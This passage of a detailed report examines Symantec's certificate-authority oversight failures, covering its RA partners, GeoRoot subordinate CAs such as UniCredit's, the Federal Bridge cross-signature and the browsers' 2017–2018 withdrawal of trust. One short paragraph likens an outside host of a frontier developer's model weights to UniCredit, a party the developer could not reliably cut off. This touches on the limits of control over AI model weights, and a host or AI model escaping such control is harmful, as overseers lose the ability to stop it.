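| 93 (as many as came from CrossCert's trial service in late 2016 and early 2017) | 94% | 48% |

The figures depend on the sample being random, so that the partner cannot influence which certificates the reviewer gets, and on the reviewer recognising a bad certificate. The second assumption is reasonable for a certificate issued to an organisation called "test". It is less reasonable for a certificate that looks normal but was issued on the basis of a telephone call that nobody made, because the reviewer would have to see the partner's records and have some reason to doubt them. The formula is also an approximation, because it treats the selection of each bad certificate as independent of the others. The exact probability is slightly higher when bad certificates are a large part of the batch.

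Sampling therefore detects repeated failures much better than isolated ones. It would have had a 97% chance of missing a single fraudulent certificate for a bank.

Timing also limits how much the quarterly sample could have helped with CrossCert. If the quarter had ended on 31 December 2016, and CrossCert had issued its 93 trial certificates at a steady rate, about 74 would have been in the batch, and the sample would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one. But Symantec's specialist would have reviewed the sample in January, and Andrew Ayer published his findings on 19 January. The sample might have let Symantec find the problem itself, perhaps two weeks sooner. A review in October would have had about a one-in-nine chance of including any of the example.com certificates of July 2016.

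As part of its remedies in 2017, Symantec promised to include future certificates for the former partners' customers in its quarterly self-audits, and to meet the 3% sampling threshold separately for each partner's territory. A sample drawn from all of Symantec's certificates might have included very few from any one partner.

### Symantec's defence and Mozilla's answer

Symantec made its fullest case in *Issue T*, where it said that it had used independent auditors, as the rules provided, and that E&Y Korea had given CrossCert clean opinions without disclosing the reduced scope. It added that CrossCert had issued all 127 test certificates either before June 2012 or after June 2016, so an audit covering July 2015 to June 2016 could not have found any of them. Symantec concluded that it needed to monitor the "scope, methodology, and practices of external auditors" more closely.

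The dates are correct, and the example.com certificates came two weeks after the audited year ended. But Symantec's argument covers only the latest audit and doesn't explain why nobody noticed the 21 certificates that CrossCert, already a partner, issued to "test" between 2010 and 2012.

The argument also counts against the practice it is meant to defend. The next audit would have covered the year to June 2017, and the Baseline Requirements recommend publishing the report within three months of the end of the period. A report on the certificates from July 2016 might not have appeared until September 2017, fourteen months later. Symantec had scheduled no earlier check on whether CrossCert's approvals were sound.

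E&Y Korea should have disclosed the limit on its scope. It may also have missed gaps in the records it examined, since Symantec later judged CrossCert's record keeping "materially deficient". If one file in ten had gaps during the audited year, a random sample of 25 would have had a 93% chance of including at least one. If only one in a hundred had them, the chance drops to 22%. Symantec did not publish the rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether E&Y Korea overlooked defects in its sample or drew a sample that had none.

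At Certsuperior, however, the licensed auditor told Symantec what was wrong. At Certisur, no auditor had tested the company against the Baseline Requirements, and Symantec could have known this from the type of audit alone. Based on these cases, Mozilla wrote that Symantec's claim of oversight "rings fairly hollow", because several of the audits were of the wrong type or did not cover all issuance. It concluded that the monitoring was "not sufficiently robust" and that only luck had kept CrossCert's conduct from being repeated elsewhere.

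Symantec had other controls, including the screening software, the exams and the public logs. In 2015 it also introduced Certification Authority Authorization, which lets a domain's owner publish a list of the CAs that may issue certificates for it. These controls had some value, but CrossCert's overrides showed that they did not replace a check on the partner, and a domain owner who authorised Symantec could not exclude CrossCert.

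Mozilla's remark about luck is harder to assess. Symantec said it had no evidence of problems with individual certificates from Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, and was reviewing the records of every active one. The three companies may have done the work properly. Mozilla objected that the review relied on the partners' own logs, which the audit faults had made suspect. Symantec answered that it would accept a log only if it matched information from a reliable outside source, and that its software would visit each website to check whether the certificate was installed there. A match would be fairly good evidence that the certificate had gone to whoever ran the site, but not that anyone had verified the organisation's name.

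The record does not establish that the other three partners were mis-issuing ordinary certificates. But Symantec probably would not have known if they were, which supports Mozilla. It let Certsuperior continue without checking any certificates from the period of the faults, and it apparently left the partners able to issue EV certificates after three of them had misused that ability.

Symantec also resisted calls to revoke everything the four partners had approved. It argued that revocation disrupts customers and should be reserved for clear security risks, and that it had "relied on at least one unqualified audit" for each of the other three. For Certsuperior, that clean audit must have been either Deloitte's one-day inspection or an earlier report from the unlicensed auditor. Symantec had initially told Mozilla that it would review its own controls over the partners and find out why it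 had missed the problem. When a mailing list member asked for the date of that review, Symantec replied that it was ending the program, rechecking all active certificates and "suspending any further investigation".

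## Organisations that ran their own signing keys under Symantec

Unlike Symantec's RA partners, customers in its GeoRoot program had their own signing keys and could sign certificates without Symantec's machine.

Symantec told Mozilla that, among its CAs for website certificates, only the GeoRoot ones ran on infrastructure it didn't control. Symantec ran the screening software that flagged CrossCert's requests, but requests from GeoRoot customers never reached it. If a GeoRoot customer signed an improper certificate, Symantec could learn of it only from the customer, an auditor or an outsider who came across it.

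GeoRoot certificates were easier to trace than those the RAs approved. The Italian bank UniCredit had a subordinate CA called "UniCredit Subordinate External", and a browser maker could block it without affecting Symantec's other customers.

### The five customers and their audits

Symantec's audit for the year to November 2015 mentions five outside companies with subordinate CAs, without naming them. Symantec's *Issue V*, posted in April 2017, identifies them as the chip maker Intel, the American health insurer Aetna, UniCredit, Google and Apple.

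| Customer | Audit position | What happened to its subordinate CA |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | No audit, by agreement with Mozilla and Microsoft | Expired in 2016 |
| Aetna | A qualified audit dated 11 May 2016, after long delays | Symantec revoked it on 30 November 2016 |
| UniCredit | An assessment dated 9 March 2016, which was not an accepted type of audit | Symantec revoked it on 18 October 2016 |
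| Google | Audited, with reports in a database that Mozilla runs for CAs | Still active in April 2017 |
| Apple | Audited, with reports in the same database | Still active in April 2017 |

The auditors wrote that they had found no report for two of the five companies and an unacceptable one for a third. Judging by Symantec's later descriptions, the two were Intel and Aetna, and the third was UniCredit. The auditors added that Symantec had not compensated by confirming the companies' certificate requests through a separate channel or reviewing whether the companies followed the Baseline Requirements.

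Unlike the faults at the RA partners, these gaps appeared in Symantec's own audit, and the previous year's audit had a similar exception. Mozilla concluded that Symantec had not pursued Aetna and UniCredit with "sufficient alacrity". Mozilla also admitted that Symantec had kept it "somewhat informed" and that Mozilla had made no comment. Symantec agreed that getting the two audits had taken too long.

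Symantec itself ran two subordinate CAs for NTT DoCoMo, a Japanese telephone company, but for years it counted them as part of GeoRoot and so left them out of its own audits, as it did with the CAs that customers ran. No other auditor covered them, because DoCoMo did not run them. Symantec's staff did the identity checks on systems that its auditors examined, but the infrastructure that the two CAs ran on was not audited until the 2015–2016 cycle.

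### UniCredit

In the Mozilla bug report *UniCredit Subordinate External issuing certificates without subject alternative name extension*, keeler listed four certificates from the bank's subordinate CA that broke the Baseline Requirements by omitting this extension, which lists the domain names for which a certificate is valid. UniCredit had put the name only in an older field, the common name, which the relevant internet standard had deprecated in 2000. One of the four also lacked the address at which a browser can check whether the certificate has been revoked.

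Somebody objected in the bug report that internet standards did not strictly require the list. Another participant answered that the Baseline Requirements exist to narrow what the standards allow, since the standards would also permit a 256-bit RSA key, which is far too weak. Omitting the list could also affect security. When a higher CA limits a subordinate to certain domains, the standards apply that limit to the list but not to the common name, so software that follows them literally could miss a forbidden domain in the common name. Mozilla's software checked both, and UniCredit's subordinate CA had no such limits.

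The fault was in both UniCredit's software and its practice statement, which dated from 2012 and treated the list of domains as optional. Symantec reported that the bank had revoked the faulty certificates, along with two more that a user had found, and had added controls to enforce the field. The bug was closed on that assurance. Then keeler found at least two certificates from June 2016 with the same fault, and Symantec told UniCredit to review everything it had issued.

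By then UniCredit's missing audit had become the larger problem. In a March 2016 Mozilla survey, Symantec had claimed to have disclosed all its intermediate CAs and their audits. That was untrue for UniCredit, and Symantec later called it an oversight. It also said that it had worked with the bank "over a long period of time" to enforce the audit requirements. But a participant in the bug discussion wrote that Google had asked UniCredit and learned that nobody had told the bank it needed an audit until after the disclosure deadline. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Symantec's effort began very late.

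Symantec's descriptions of what UniCredit produced also vary. In April 2017 it mentioned the assessment dated 9 March 2016, and elsewhere it mentioned an inadequate one that it received in July 2016. When Mozilla asked for copies, Symantec (2017) replied that the bank had an internal assessment and an audit against the criteria of ETSI, a European standards body. Symantec could not establish whether ETSI's scheme recognised the auditor, and it told Mozilla that there was no audit to release.

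Symantec then negotiated an end to the arrangement. UniCredit would stop issuing certificates on 30 September 2016 and move to a service that Symantec ran, for which the bank needed no audit of its own. From then until 30 November, it could use its key only to sign revocation lists, the published lists of cancelled certificates. Symantec would then revoke the subordinate CA. Aetna got similar terms. Symantec described the plan to Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple in a letter of 6 September, without naming the two companies. It later said that none of the four replied until the following March.

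On 3 October UniCredit issued another certificate. A member of the public found it in the CT logs and posted the link in the bug. Google announced that it would put UniCredit's subordinate CA on Chrome's block list, saying that Symantec had been unable to maintain suitable audits and UniCredit had been unable to keep to its contract. Symantec wrote that UniCredit had called the certificate a misunderstanding and had revoked it, but that the terms had been clear. It announced that it would revoke the subordinate CA on 25 October, but brought the date forward and revoked it on 18 October.

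Symantec later called this prompt, but it came fifteen days after the certificate, and Symantec's announcement in the bug came after Google's. Google's block also had more effect on Chrome's users. Eric Mill explained in the discussion under Stradling (2016), *Intermediate certificate disclosure deadline in 2 weeks*, that Chrome and Firefox generally ignored CAs' own revocation lists for subordinate CAs and relied on lists that the browser makers maintained. Mozilla later added the four UniCredit certificates that Symantec had revoked to Firefox's list.

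### Why Symantec waited

Symantec gave a commercial reason for the two months' grace, saying that customers were its "top priority" and that it wanted to minimise disruption while UniCredit replaced its certificates. Immediate revocation would have made every certificate from UniCredit's subordinate CA unusable in software that checked for revocation, and the bank's customers might have seen error pages when they tried to reach their accounts.

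Mozilla replied that Symantec should have revoked the subordinate CA as soon as it took away UniCredit's right to issue certificates. Mozilla read the Baseline Requirements as allowing an exception only if a higher CA took over the revocation list and the online status service, which Symantec had not done. When a list member asked why, Symantec answered that UniCredit ran the CA itself and that Symantec could not use the CA's private key.

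The exception was of little use to Symantec because UniCredit held the key that signed the list. Symantec could cut the bank off at once and accept the disruption, or leave the key working and trust the bank not to misuse it. It might have avoided this choice by arranging in advance to take over these services if the relationship ended. Mozilla presumed that the rule was meant to stop a discredited operator from adding risk after its dismissal, and the certificate of 3 October was a small example of that risk.

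In Symantec's favour, Aetna kept to the same kind of agreement, and Symantec revoked Aetna's subordinate CA on 30 November as planned. The bug report also does not mention any UniCredit certificate for someone else's domain; the faulty ones were for addresses such as www.unicredit.it. But Symantec had much less control over UniCredit than over CrossCert. It locked out CrossCert's staff within hours of tracing the test certificates, whereas UniCredit signed another working certificate after Symantec had ordered it to stop.

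### The Federal Bridge

A subordinate CA can also sign certificates for further CAs, which can then do the same. A higher CA can limit or prevent this by writing a path length into the subordinate's certificate, which sets how many more CAs may come below it. The browser checks the signatures in the chain but not whether the company at the top knows about the one at the bottom.

This happened on a large scale with the US government's Federal Public Key Infrastructure (Federal PKI), a network of CAs for government agencies and the organisations that deal with them. Each participant exchanges signatures with a central CA, the Federal Bridge CA, so an agency can check certificates from another participant without installing that participant's root. Signing another CA's existing key is called cross-signing.

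VeriSign, whose certificate business Symantec bought in 2010, cross-signed the Bridge in 2009. By 2016 the chain ran from VeriSign Universal Root, which browsers trusted, to the intermediate VeriSign Class 3 SSP Intermediate CA - G2, and then to the Federal Bridge CA 2013. The Bridge had signed the participants' CAs, so as far as Mozilla's reviewer could tell, a browser that accepted the root also accepted every certificate in the Federal PKI.

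Kenneth Myers, a contractor who supported the Federal PKI, said in June 2016 that it had 254 CAs and more than 22 million active certificates, for people as well as devices. Mozilla knew that some of these CAs had no audit. The government had applied to have its own root included in Firefox, but Mozilla thought approval was unlikely because the whole system would have had to meet Mozilla's policies. Symantec's signature gave the system the same trust as inclusion would have, without that review.

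Some of the participants were also bridges. Ben Wilson, then of DigiCert, another commercial CA, posted a list in the same discussion that includes the CertiPath Bridge, the SAFE Bridge and the STRAC Bridge, as well as CAs named for the State of Illinois and the Department of Defense. DigiCert ran one set of CAs for the public web, which Mozilla had approved, and another for the Federal PKI, which DigiCert had never submitted to Mozilla. Firefox now trusted the second set because of another company's signature. Wilson could not enter these CAs in Mozilla's database, since only the CA that had cross-signed the Bridge had access to that part of it.

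Mozilla held Symantec technically responsible for every certificate issued under the Bridge, including any that broke the Baseline Requirements. But Symantec could supervise only the part of the Federal PKI that it ran. Mozilla asked whether others in the system could have issued EV certificates by inserting Symantec's EV identifier, the code that made a browser display the company's name. Symantec said it could not answer definitively, but thought the authority in charge of the Federal PKI would very probably have noticed, since it reviewed sample certificates every year. Nobody in the discussion reported any misuse, but nobody claimed to have examined all the certificates.

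Symantec partly blamed the browsers, which did not process the policy codes in Federal PKI certificates. These codes restrict how other participants' software should treat the certificates. That explains how participants could regard the system as properly limited, but it is a weak defence for a CA whose business is to issue certificates that browsers accept. Symantec also said it had been looking into the cross-signature since 2014. Mozilla had the impression that Symantec did not understand the effect on browsers until Mill pointed it out in February 2016. Mozilla offered three descriptions of what Symantec had known and asked it to choose one, but Symantec replied with a short history and did not choose.

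IdenTrust, a CA that had also cross-signed the Bridge, revoked its signature about a week after Mozilla notified it. Symantec let its own expire in July. Myers had warned that if Symantec revoked its signature, federal users would no longer trust certificates from organisations under Symantec. Mill answered that the two signatures were independent, so revoking Symantec's would only stop browsers from trusting the Bridge, and the Bridge's signature on Symantec's CA would still serve federal users. Myers then explained that the obstacle was the agreement with the government, which required signatures in both directions. Stradling suggested blocking the Bridge only in Firefox's list, if federal users did not depend on it, and leaving Symantec's revocation list unchanged.

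Mill was right about the technology, and IdenTrust's quick revocation suggests that such agreements could be changed. But IdenTrust took part under a different program, which Myers says had dropped the two-way requirement at about that time, so Symantec may have had a harder negotiation. In the meantime, browser users, who were not party to the agreement between Symantec and the government, bore its risk.

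### Capability and intent

During the same discussion, an employee of TWCA, a Taiwanese CA, asked whether CAs had to disclose a subordinate that no longer issued certificates. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert answered that whether the subordinate was issuing was irrelevant. Stradling agreed, adding that a lack of intent to issue certificates would not stop an attack like the one on DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that attackers broke into in 2011 and used to issue certificates of their own.

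Mozilla writes in its dossier that its policy "is based on capability, not intent". A subordinate CA that can issue website certificates Firefox accepts needs either technical limits in its own certificate or the full set of audits, however its operator plans to use it.

Mozilla came close to setting the principle aside in 2017. It had found that two of Symantec's intermediates, including the G2 intermediate that had signed the Federal Bridge, had only the general WebTrust audit and no audit against the Baseline Requirements. Each had about fifteen subordinate CAs for particular companies below it. On 21 April, in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, Markham (2017) announced for Mozilla that he had removed the issue from the list for lack of evidence, since Symantec had published further audits.

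Ryan Sleevi objected that these were the wrong audits. He pointed out that Mozilla had required a Baseline audit of CAs in Belgium to attest that they had issued no website certificates, so it would be inconsistent to excuse Symantec. He also found evidence that customers had used the intermediates to issue server certificates. Symantec had written that customers issued certificates from them for Windows domain controllers, the servers that manage logins on a company's network, and Microsoft's documentation requires a domain controller's certificate to work as a server certificate. Markham restored the issue on 25 April.

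Symantec said in its defence that these subordinate CAs ran on its own machines, where software settings limited what each could sign. In all cases but one, the settings prevented them from signing website certificates. The exception was a government contractor, which had issued 33 domain controller certificates, four of them still valid in May 2017. Symantec added that none of the certificates contained domain names. If so, they would have been of little use for impersonating a public website.

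Symantec and Mozilla meant different things by capability. Symantec looked at what its systems were set to sign, and Mozilla at what a browser would accept if someone signed it. Mozilla's test suits a root program better because anyone can read the limits in a certificate, while only Symantec can see its settings, and it can change them. The settings already had an exception, and Symantec disclosed its details only when questioned.

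The auditors also left eight subordinate CAs off their list because they had not issued any certificates, or had no valid ones, during the audited period. According to Symantec, only one of the eight, a CA for a State of Florida agency, had ever issued a certificate. Symantec said that the auditors still checked the security of idle CAs, and promised that future reports would name every CA capable of issuing. It also planned to move the whole program to private roots and revoke the publicly trusted versions on 24 May 2017.

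Mozilla made an exception to its own principle for Intel's GeoRoot CA. It agreed privately that the CA needed no audit, because Intel had put it in storage and took it out only once a quarter to sign a revocation list. The exemption was sensible, since a key in storage is much harder to steal than one on a running server. But Intel could still have signed a certificate for any domain when it took the key out, and Mozilla was trusting it not to.

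A company that hosts a frontier developer's model weights is closer to UniCredit than to CrossCert. The developer could cut off an outsider who only queries the model by closing their account, but it could not rely on that to stop a host that ignored an instruction to stop.

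## How the browsers withdrew trust from Symantec, 2017 to 2018

Google blocked UniCredit's subordinate CA in October 2016 without needing anyone's agreement, and only that bank's certificates stopped working in Chrome. Withdrawing trust from Symantec took much longer because a large part of the web depended on its roots. Google proposed the withdrawal in March 2017, and Chrome and Firefox completed it in late 2018.

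### Google's proposal of 23 March 2017

Ryan Sleevi published the Chrome team's proposal on blink-dev, a public mailing list where Chrome's developers discuss changes to web features. Google had not used that process for a CA before, and said it wanted more transparency and public participation.

Sleevi mainly objected that Symantec had let at least four outside companies use its systems to issue certificates without overseeing them as the rules required. When Symantec received evidence of their failures, it did not tell the browser makers promptly or recognise how serious the evidence was. The known number of affected certificates had grown with each set of questions from the Chrome team, and full disclosure had taken more than a month. Because these failures followed the test certificates of 2015, the team no longer had confidence in how Symantec had issued certificates over several years.

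Under the proposal, Chrome would immediately stop showing the organisation's name beside the address for sites with Symantec EV certificates, and would not restore it for at least a year. The certificates would still work, so connections to sites such as PayPal would remain secure. Sleevi argued that Symantec had not checked organisations' details well enough to justify showing their names. The Chrome team treated this as a medium-severity security fault, comparable to a faked address bar.

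Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if they expired within nine months, at a time when the rules allowed up to 39 months. The limit would shorten the life of any further bad certificate. If Google later had to distrust Symantec completely, every site would already be due for a new certificate within nine months.

Chrome would limit the lifetime of existing certificates and lower the limit by six months with each release, from 33 months in Chrome 59 (June 2017) to nine months in Chrome 64 (early 2018). The stable version of Chrome 63 would keep the previous limit because many companies avoid changing their systems during the winter holidays. Owners of older certificates would have to replace them, and Symantec would have to check those owners again.

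This rule was hard to apply because Sleevi had described it in two ways. In his post he measured a certificate's whole lifetime, from its first valid day to its last, but in a supporting document he measured its age, from its first valid day to the present. Measured by lifetime, a two-year certificate issued on 1 March 2017 would have stopped working in Chrome 61, in September 2017, because its 24 months exceeded the 21 allowed. Measured by age, it would have worked until Chrome 64. Andrew Ayer pointed out the difference, and Sleevi asked readers to treat the document as the proposal. *Symantec vs. Google* (Ullrich, 2017), a guide for network administrators, also calculated by age.

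Site owners raised other objections on the list. Some asked for warnings that would grow more severe over time, so that sites would not fail without notice. Sleevi answered that the team had considered this, but that a browser that only shows a warning still sends private data, such as login cookies, over the suspect connection. One owner accused Google of punishing innocent customers and suggested making Symantec repeat its checks under audit instead. The customers had done nothing wrong, but Symantec was already reviewing its partners' work, and Sleevi had criticised that review in his post for relying on information known to be unreliable.

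### What Google could do and what held it back

A browser can refuse a certificate even when every signature in the chain is valid. Google writes Chrome's code, so it could add a rule against Symantec's roots and deliver it in the next update. It didn't need a court order or consent from Symantec or the sites that used its certificates. Google kept this power despite the public discussion, and in July 2017 it skipped the approval step that the blink-dev process normally requires, treating the matter as "a product-level decision".

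But Symantec was so large that using this power quickly would have been disruptive. Sleevi cited a two-year-old figure in which Symantec accounted for 30% of valid certificates, and noted that its share had since fallen. He also cited Firefox data in which Symantec accounted for 42% of certificate validations. Firefox recorded a validation each time it checked a certificate, so a busy site was counted many times. Sleevi warned that the 42% figure significantly overstated the likely impact, partly because some busy sites renewed their certificates automatically. Neither figure is a share of websites, although *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*, a commentary on the dispute, claimed that more than 30% of all sites used Symantec.

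Immediate distrust would have made a great many sites show errors, and their owners would have had to buy certificates elsewhere without time to compare sellers. Sleevi also worried that users who saw so many errors would learn to ignore them. If only one browser distrusted a CA, users would tend to blame the browser. Some sites also had a technical reason to stay with Symantec, which had bought several of the oldest CAs, including VeriSign, Thawte and Equifax. Some older devices accepted the roots of those CAs but not those of newer companies.

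Browser makers had acted faster against smaller CAs. David Ross, a member of Mozilla's mailing list, recalled that they had abruptly stopped trusting DigiNotar and that "the world did not end." Jakob Bohm, another member, replied that DigiNotar had mostly served one country, so distrusting it had carried much less risk.

### 127 or 30,000

Sleevi wrote that the initial set of 127 certificates "has expanded to include at least 30,000". Symantec replied the next day in a blog post, which the commentary reproduces in full. It called Google's statements about its past mis-issuance "exaggerated and misleading" and the announcement unexpected and irresponsible. It wrote that only 127 certificates had been mis-issued and that they had not harmed consumers. Symantec noted that it had dismissed CrossCert and was ending its RA program, a step that other public CAs had not yet taken. It argued that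 Google had singled it out, although all major CAs had mis-issued certificates and the test certificates had come from several of them. Symantec also cited its support for Certificate Transparency and for the system that lets domain owners list permitted CAs, and offered to discuss the matter with Google.

The two companies were counting different things. Symantec's 127 were the certificates it had confirmed as improper after Ayer's search for words like "test". Sleevi did not itemise his 30,000 in the post, but the figure fits the number of still-valid certificates that Symantec's four partners had approved. Mozilla gave more than 10,000 for CrossCert and more than 20,000 for the other three, and Symantec's count of 19 April was 31,489.

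The checks behind these certificates were unreliable because CrossCert's records were incomplete and the partners' audits were faulty, though nobody had shown that most of the certificates were wrong. Under the Baseline Requirements, a CA must document its checks, so a CrossCert certificate without proper records broke the rules even if its holder owned the domain. The case for calling Certisign's 13,521 certificates mis-issued was much weaker because its audits were mostly in order.

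Symantec therefore had a fair complaint about the wording. Sleevi had cited the 30,000 certificates as part of an "increasing scope of misissuance", and journalists took him to mean that all of them had been misissued. CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec-Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* quotes a report that the Chrome team had concluded that at least 30,000 certificates "have been misissued". But Symantec's figure of 127 was also too low a measure of the damage.

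Symantec's own review gave a better estimate. By April 2017 Symantec had examined most of the partners' active certificates, with these results.

| Partner | Active certificates | Reviewed | With errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | 10,603 | 8,459 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Certsuperior | 4,430 | 4,316 | 228 | 5.3% |
| Certisign | 13,521 | 8,685 | 34 | 0.4% |
| Certisur | 2,935 | 1,550 | 12 | 0.8% |
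| Total | 31,489 | 23,010 | 474 | 2.1% |

(The reviewed column adds Symantec's counts of certificates with and without errors. Symantec wrote that it had reviewed 64% of Certisur's certificates, but its figures give 53%.) None of the 474 can be among the original 127, which had all expired or been revoked by 20 January. If the unreviewed certificates had the same error rates, the full review would have found about 560 faulty ones.

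Most of the errors Symantec described were minor, such as misspelled organisation names and an outdated name for Mexico City. In other cases, it had received too little documentation to support the applicant's details. Symantec did not report any certificate issued to someone with no right to the domain, though the missing documents mean this could have happened in some cases. It rechecked only CrossCert's certificates from scratch, so the four error rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, Certsuperior had the worst audit and the highest error rate, while Certisign had the fewest audit faults and the lowest error rate. Symantec had Certsuperior's bad audit in 2016 and could have started this review then.

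Symantec claimed that no consumer had been harmed, and Google did not name a victim. But Symantec could not have known for certain, because an attack with a false certificate is designed to go unnoticed.

Symantec was right that other CAs had similar certificates, as more than half of the roughly 270 that Ayer reported came from them. Rowley (2017) wrote in *Test Certificates* that DigiCert had searched for test certificates under its own roots and asked Verizon to revoke those it found. Verizon had revoked two, and 26 remained. But Sleevi had also accused Symantec of failing to supervise four companies and of withholding what it knew. Symantec's blog post did not answer these accusations beyond a general assurance about "extensive controls".

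### The end of the RA program

Symantec's claim to be ahead of other CAs in closing its RA program was reasonable, since the CA/Browser Forum did not require all CAs to do their own domain checks until that July. But the other partners did not stop at once. According to Symantec, Certsuperior last checked an applicant on 4 April, Certisign on 11 April and Certisur on 14 April, two months after Symantec announced the end of the program.

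The four were the last of a larger group. Symantec had ended the same arrangement with ten other companies between 2011 and 2014, and it had no audits for any of them. Checks by six of the ten still supported 340 active certificates, because the rules let a CA reuse the results of a check for up to 39 months. Symantec stopped reusing the last of these results in 2017.

Symantec chose to recheck the partners' certificates and revoke only those with errors. Mozilla pointed to section 4.9.1.1 of the Baseline Requirements, under which a CA "SHALL revoke" a certificate once it learns that the certificate was not issued according to the rules. This was a strong argument for revoking CrossCert's certificates, because Symantec had admitted that CrossCert's records met neither Symantec's requirements nor the Forum's. For the other three partners, Symantec would have had to treat a bad audit as proof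 that every certificate issued during the period broke the rules, and the section does not clearly require that.

The review partly supports Symantec's argument that revoking every certificate would have been needlessly disruptive. About 98% of the CrossCert certificates reviewed passed, so revoking them all would have disrupted thousands of legitimate sites to remove about 250 bad certificates. But Symantec did not know this in February. Until the review was finished, Symantec was asking browser users to rely on checks that it would not itself accept for new orders.

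### Handing issuance to an independent company

The Chrome team met Symantec on 12 May and published a revised plan a week later. Markham (2017), in *Google Plan for Symantec posted*, copied it to Mozilla's list for comment. The plan dropped the nine-month limit and the removal of EV status. It called for Symantec to stop issuing website certificates from its existing systems by 8 August 2017. One or more independent companies, which Google called Managed CAs, would issue them on Symantec's behalf until Symantec had built a new platform that the browser makers accepted.

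Many of Google's conditions corresponded to failures in the RA program:

- A Managed CA had to have run roots that Google's own operating systems had trusted for at least two years. It also had to accept that any mis-issuance on Symantec's behalf would count against its own CAs, and Symantec had to accept the same for its CAs.
- From 1 November 2017 the Managed CA would have to check domains itself, and from 1 February 2018 it would have to do every check itself. Symantec could collect applicants' documents but not judge them.
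- It had to have audits against both the general and the Baseline criteria, covering every place that held key material. In the first year no audit period could exceed 90 days.
- Each certificate had to contain a code showing how much of its information the Managed CA had checked, and Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only through a list of approved intermediates.

The certificate alone would therefore have shown an outsider which company had checked it and how thoroughly, unlike CrossCert's certificates.

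Symantec welcomed the plan as less disruptive for its customers. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla did not see why the remedy should involve another outside party, since her most serious concerns about Symantec were its outside RAs and subordinate CAs. She would have preferred Symantec to hire staff, do the checks itself and undergo more audits.

She points out an oddity in the plan, but a Managed CA had much more to lose than CrossCert. CrossCert made its mistakes under Symantec's name, while a Managed CA would have risked the browsers' trust in its own roots. Google also thought that Symantec itself had failed at supervision and disclosure, and that hiring more staff would not have fixed this. Still, Google was relying on the general good conduct of the company chosen, and DigiCert, which Symantec later picked, had just found improper test certificates under its own roots.

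### The final plan and the line at 1 June 2016

Darin Fisher published Chrome's final plan on 27 July 2017, and Markham (2017) forwarded it to Mozilla's mailing list in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. The independent infrastructure was to be ready to take over all issuance by 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, due on 17 April 2018, would reject every Symantec certificate issued before 1 June 2016. Chrome 70, due on 23 October 2018, would reject every certificate from Symantec's old systems.

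The line was the date from which Google had required Symantec to log its certificates publicly, as set out in Sleevi's 2015 post. Nobody outside Symantec could be sure of having seen every certificate issued before then. Alex Gaynor, a member of Mozilla's list, compared these older certificates to an iceberg. Another member suggested that Mozilla relax the deadline if Symantec logged all of them, with a penalty if anyone later found one that was missing.

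Certificates issued after the date were more visible, but not necessarily better checked. Of CrossCert's 127 certificates, 106 were issued after it. Logging had exposed those 106, but it would not have revealed an ordinary-looking certificate approved without a proper telephone call, so the browsers eventually withdrew trust from the newer certificates too.

Google's first proposal would have ended trust in the oldest certificates in August 2017, and Markham suggested 1 December 2017 for all certificates issued before the cutoff date. Fisher explained that the date moved to April 2018 because October 2017 gave site owners too little notice and December fell in the period when many companies freeze their systems. Fisher added that browser versions due in early 2018 would have reached testers, or gone through the final stage of development, around the holidays.

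Gaynor thought the holiday argument made no sense, because a company with a December freeze could replace its certificate before then. He also warned against rewarding CAs for drawing out the process. Jonathan Rudenberg added that Symantec could have started warning its customers in March, when it first saw Google's proposal. Vincent Lynch, who worked for a seller of Symantec certificates but wrote in a personal capacity, argued that one date for all browsers would be easier to communicate than two.

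J.C. Jones of Mozilla agreed that December was practical, but he recommended April. Google had chosen April, so Chrome's users would be exposed until then whatever Mozilla did. If Mozilla had acted in December, Firefox's users would have seen errors on sites that still worked in Chrome, and Mozilla would have had to explain why. Mozilla then adopted dates close to Google's.

Gaynor's argument about the holidays was stronger, because an owner who started in August 2017 could have finished well before them. But Jones's point shows why the timing depended largely on the slowest large browser. A browser maker that acts alone gives its users some protection, but also a reason to switch to a browser that still opens their bank's site.

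### The sale to DigiCert

Symantec never built the new platform. It chose DigiCert to run the independent infrastructure and decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business. Böck (2017), in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*, reported the sale on 31 August and said the announcement came shortly after Google's final plan. According to Microsoft, the acquisition went through in 2017.

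This changed what the plan meant for Symantec, because in May Google had described a temporary arrangement, after which Symantec could return with new roots. According to Qualys' *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017), the March proposal would have completely paralysed Symantec's business. Böck called the final plan "significantly milder", as it gave Symantec more time and let it move customers to DigiCert without a gap. But a CA that cannot issue from its own systems has less reason to stay in the market, and Symantec left within months.

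### What Chrome and Firefox did

| Release | Date | Effect on Symantec certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 62 | October 2017 | Warnings in the tools for web developers |
| Firefox 58 | January 2018 | Warnings in the tools for web developers |
| Chrome 65 | Early 2018 | Rejected those from the old systems issued after 1 December 2017 |
| Chrome 66 | April 2018 | Rejected those issued before 1 June 2016 |
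| Firefox 60 | May 2018 | Rejected those issued before 1 June 2016 |
| Chrome 70 | From October 2018, in stages | Rejected all from the old systems |
| Firefox 64 | Late 2018 | Rejected all, with a few exceptions |

The change in Chrome 65 affected few sites. According to Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018), a customer needed a special agreement with DigiCert to get a certificate from the old systems after 1 December 2017, and such certificates were meant only for old devices.

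The change in Firefox 60 also went smoothly. According to Mozilla's figure, reported by SecurityWeek, it affected less than 0.15% of websites, since most owners had already replaced their old certificates. That summer, about 3.5% of the million most popular sites still had certificates that the final stage would break.

In the final stage, Chrome 70 rejected the remaining certificates for a small percentage of users at first, and Google extended this to everyone over several weeks, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Affected users who visited a site with one of these certificates saw a full-page error. If a page only loaded images or scripts from such a site, those failed to load and the page might not work properly. Chrome 71 rejected the certificates for everyone from its release.

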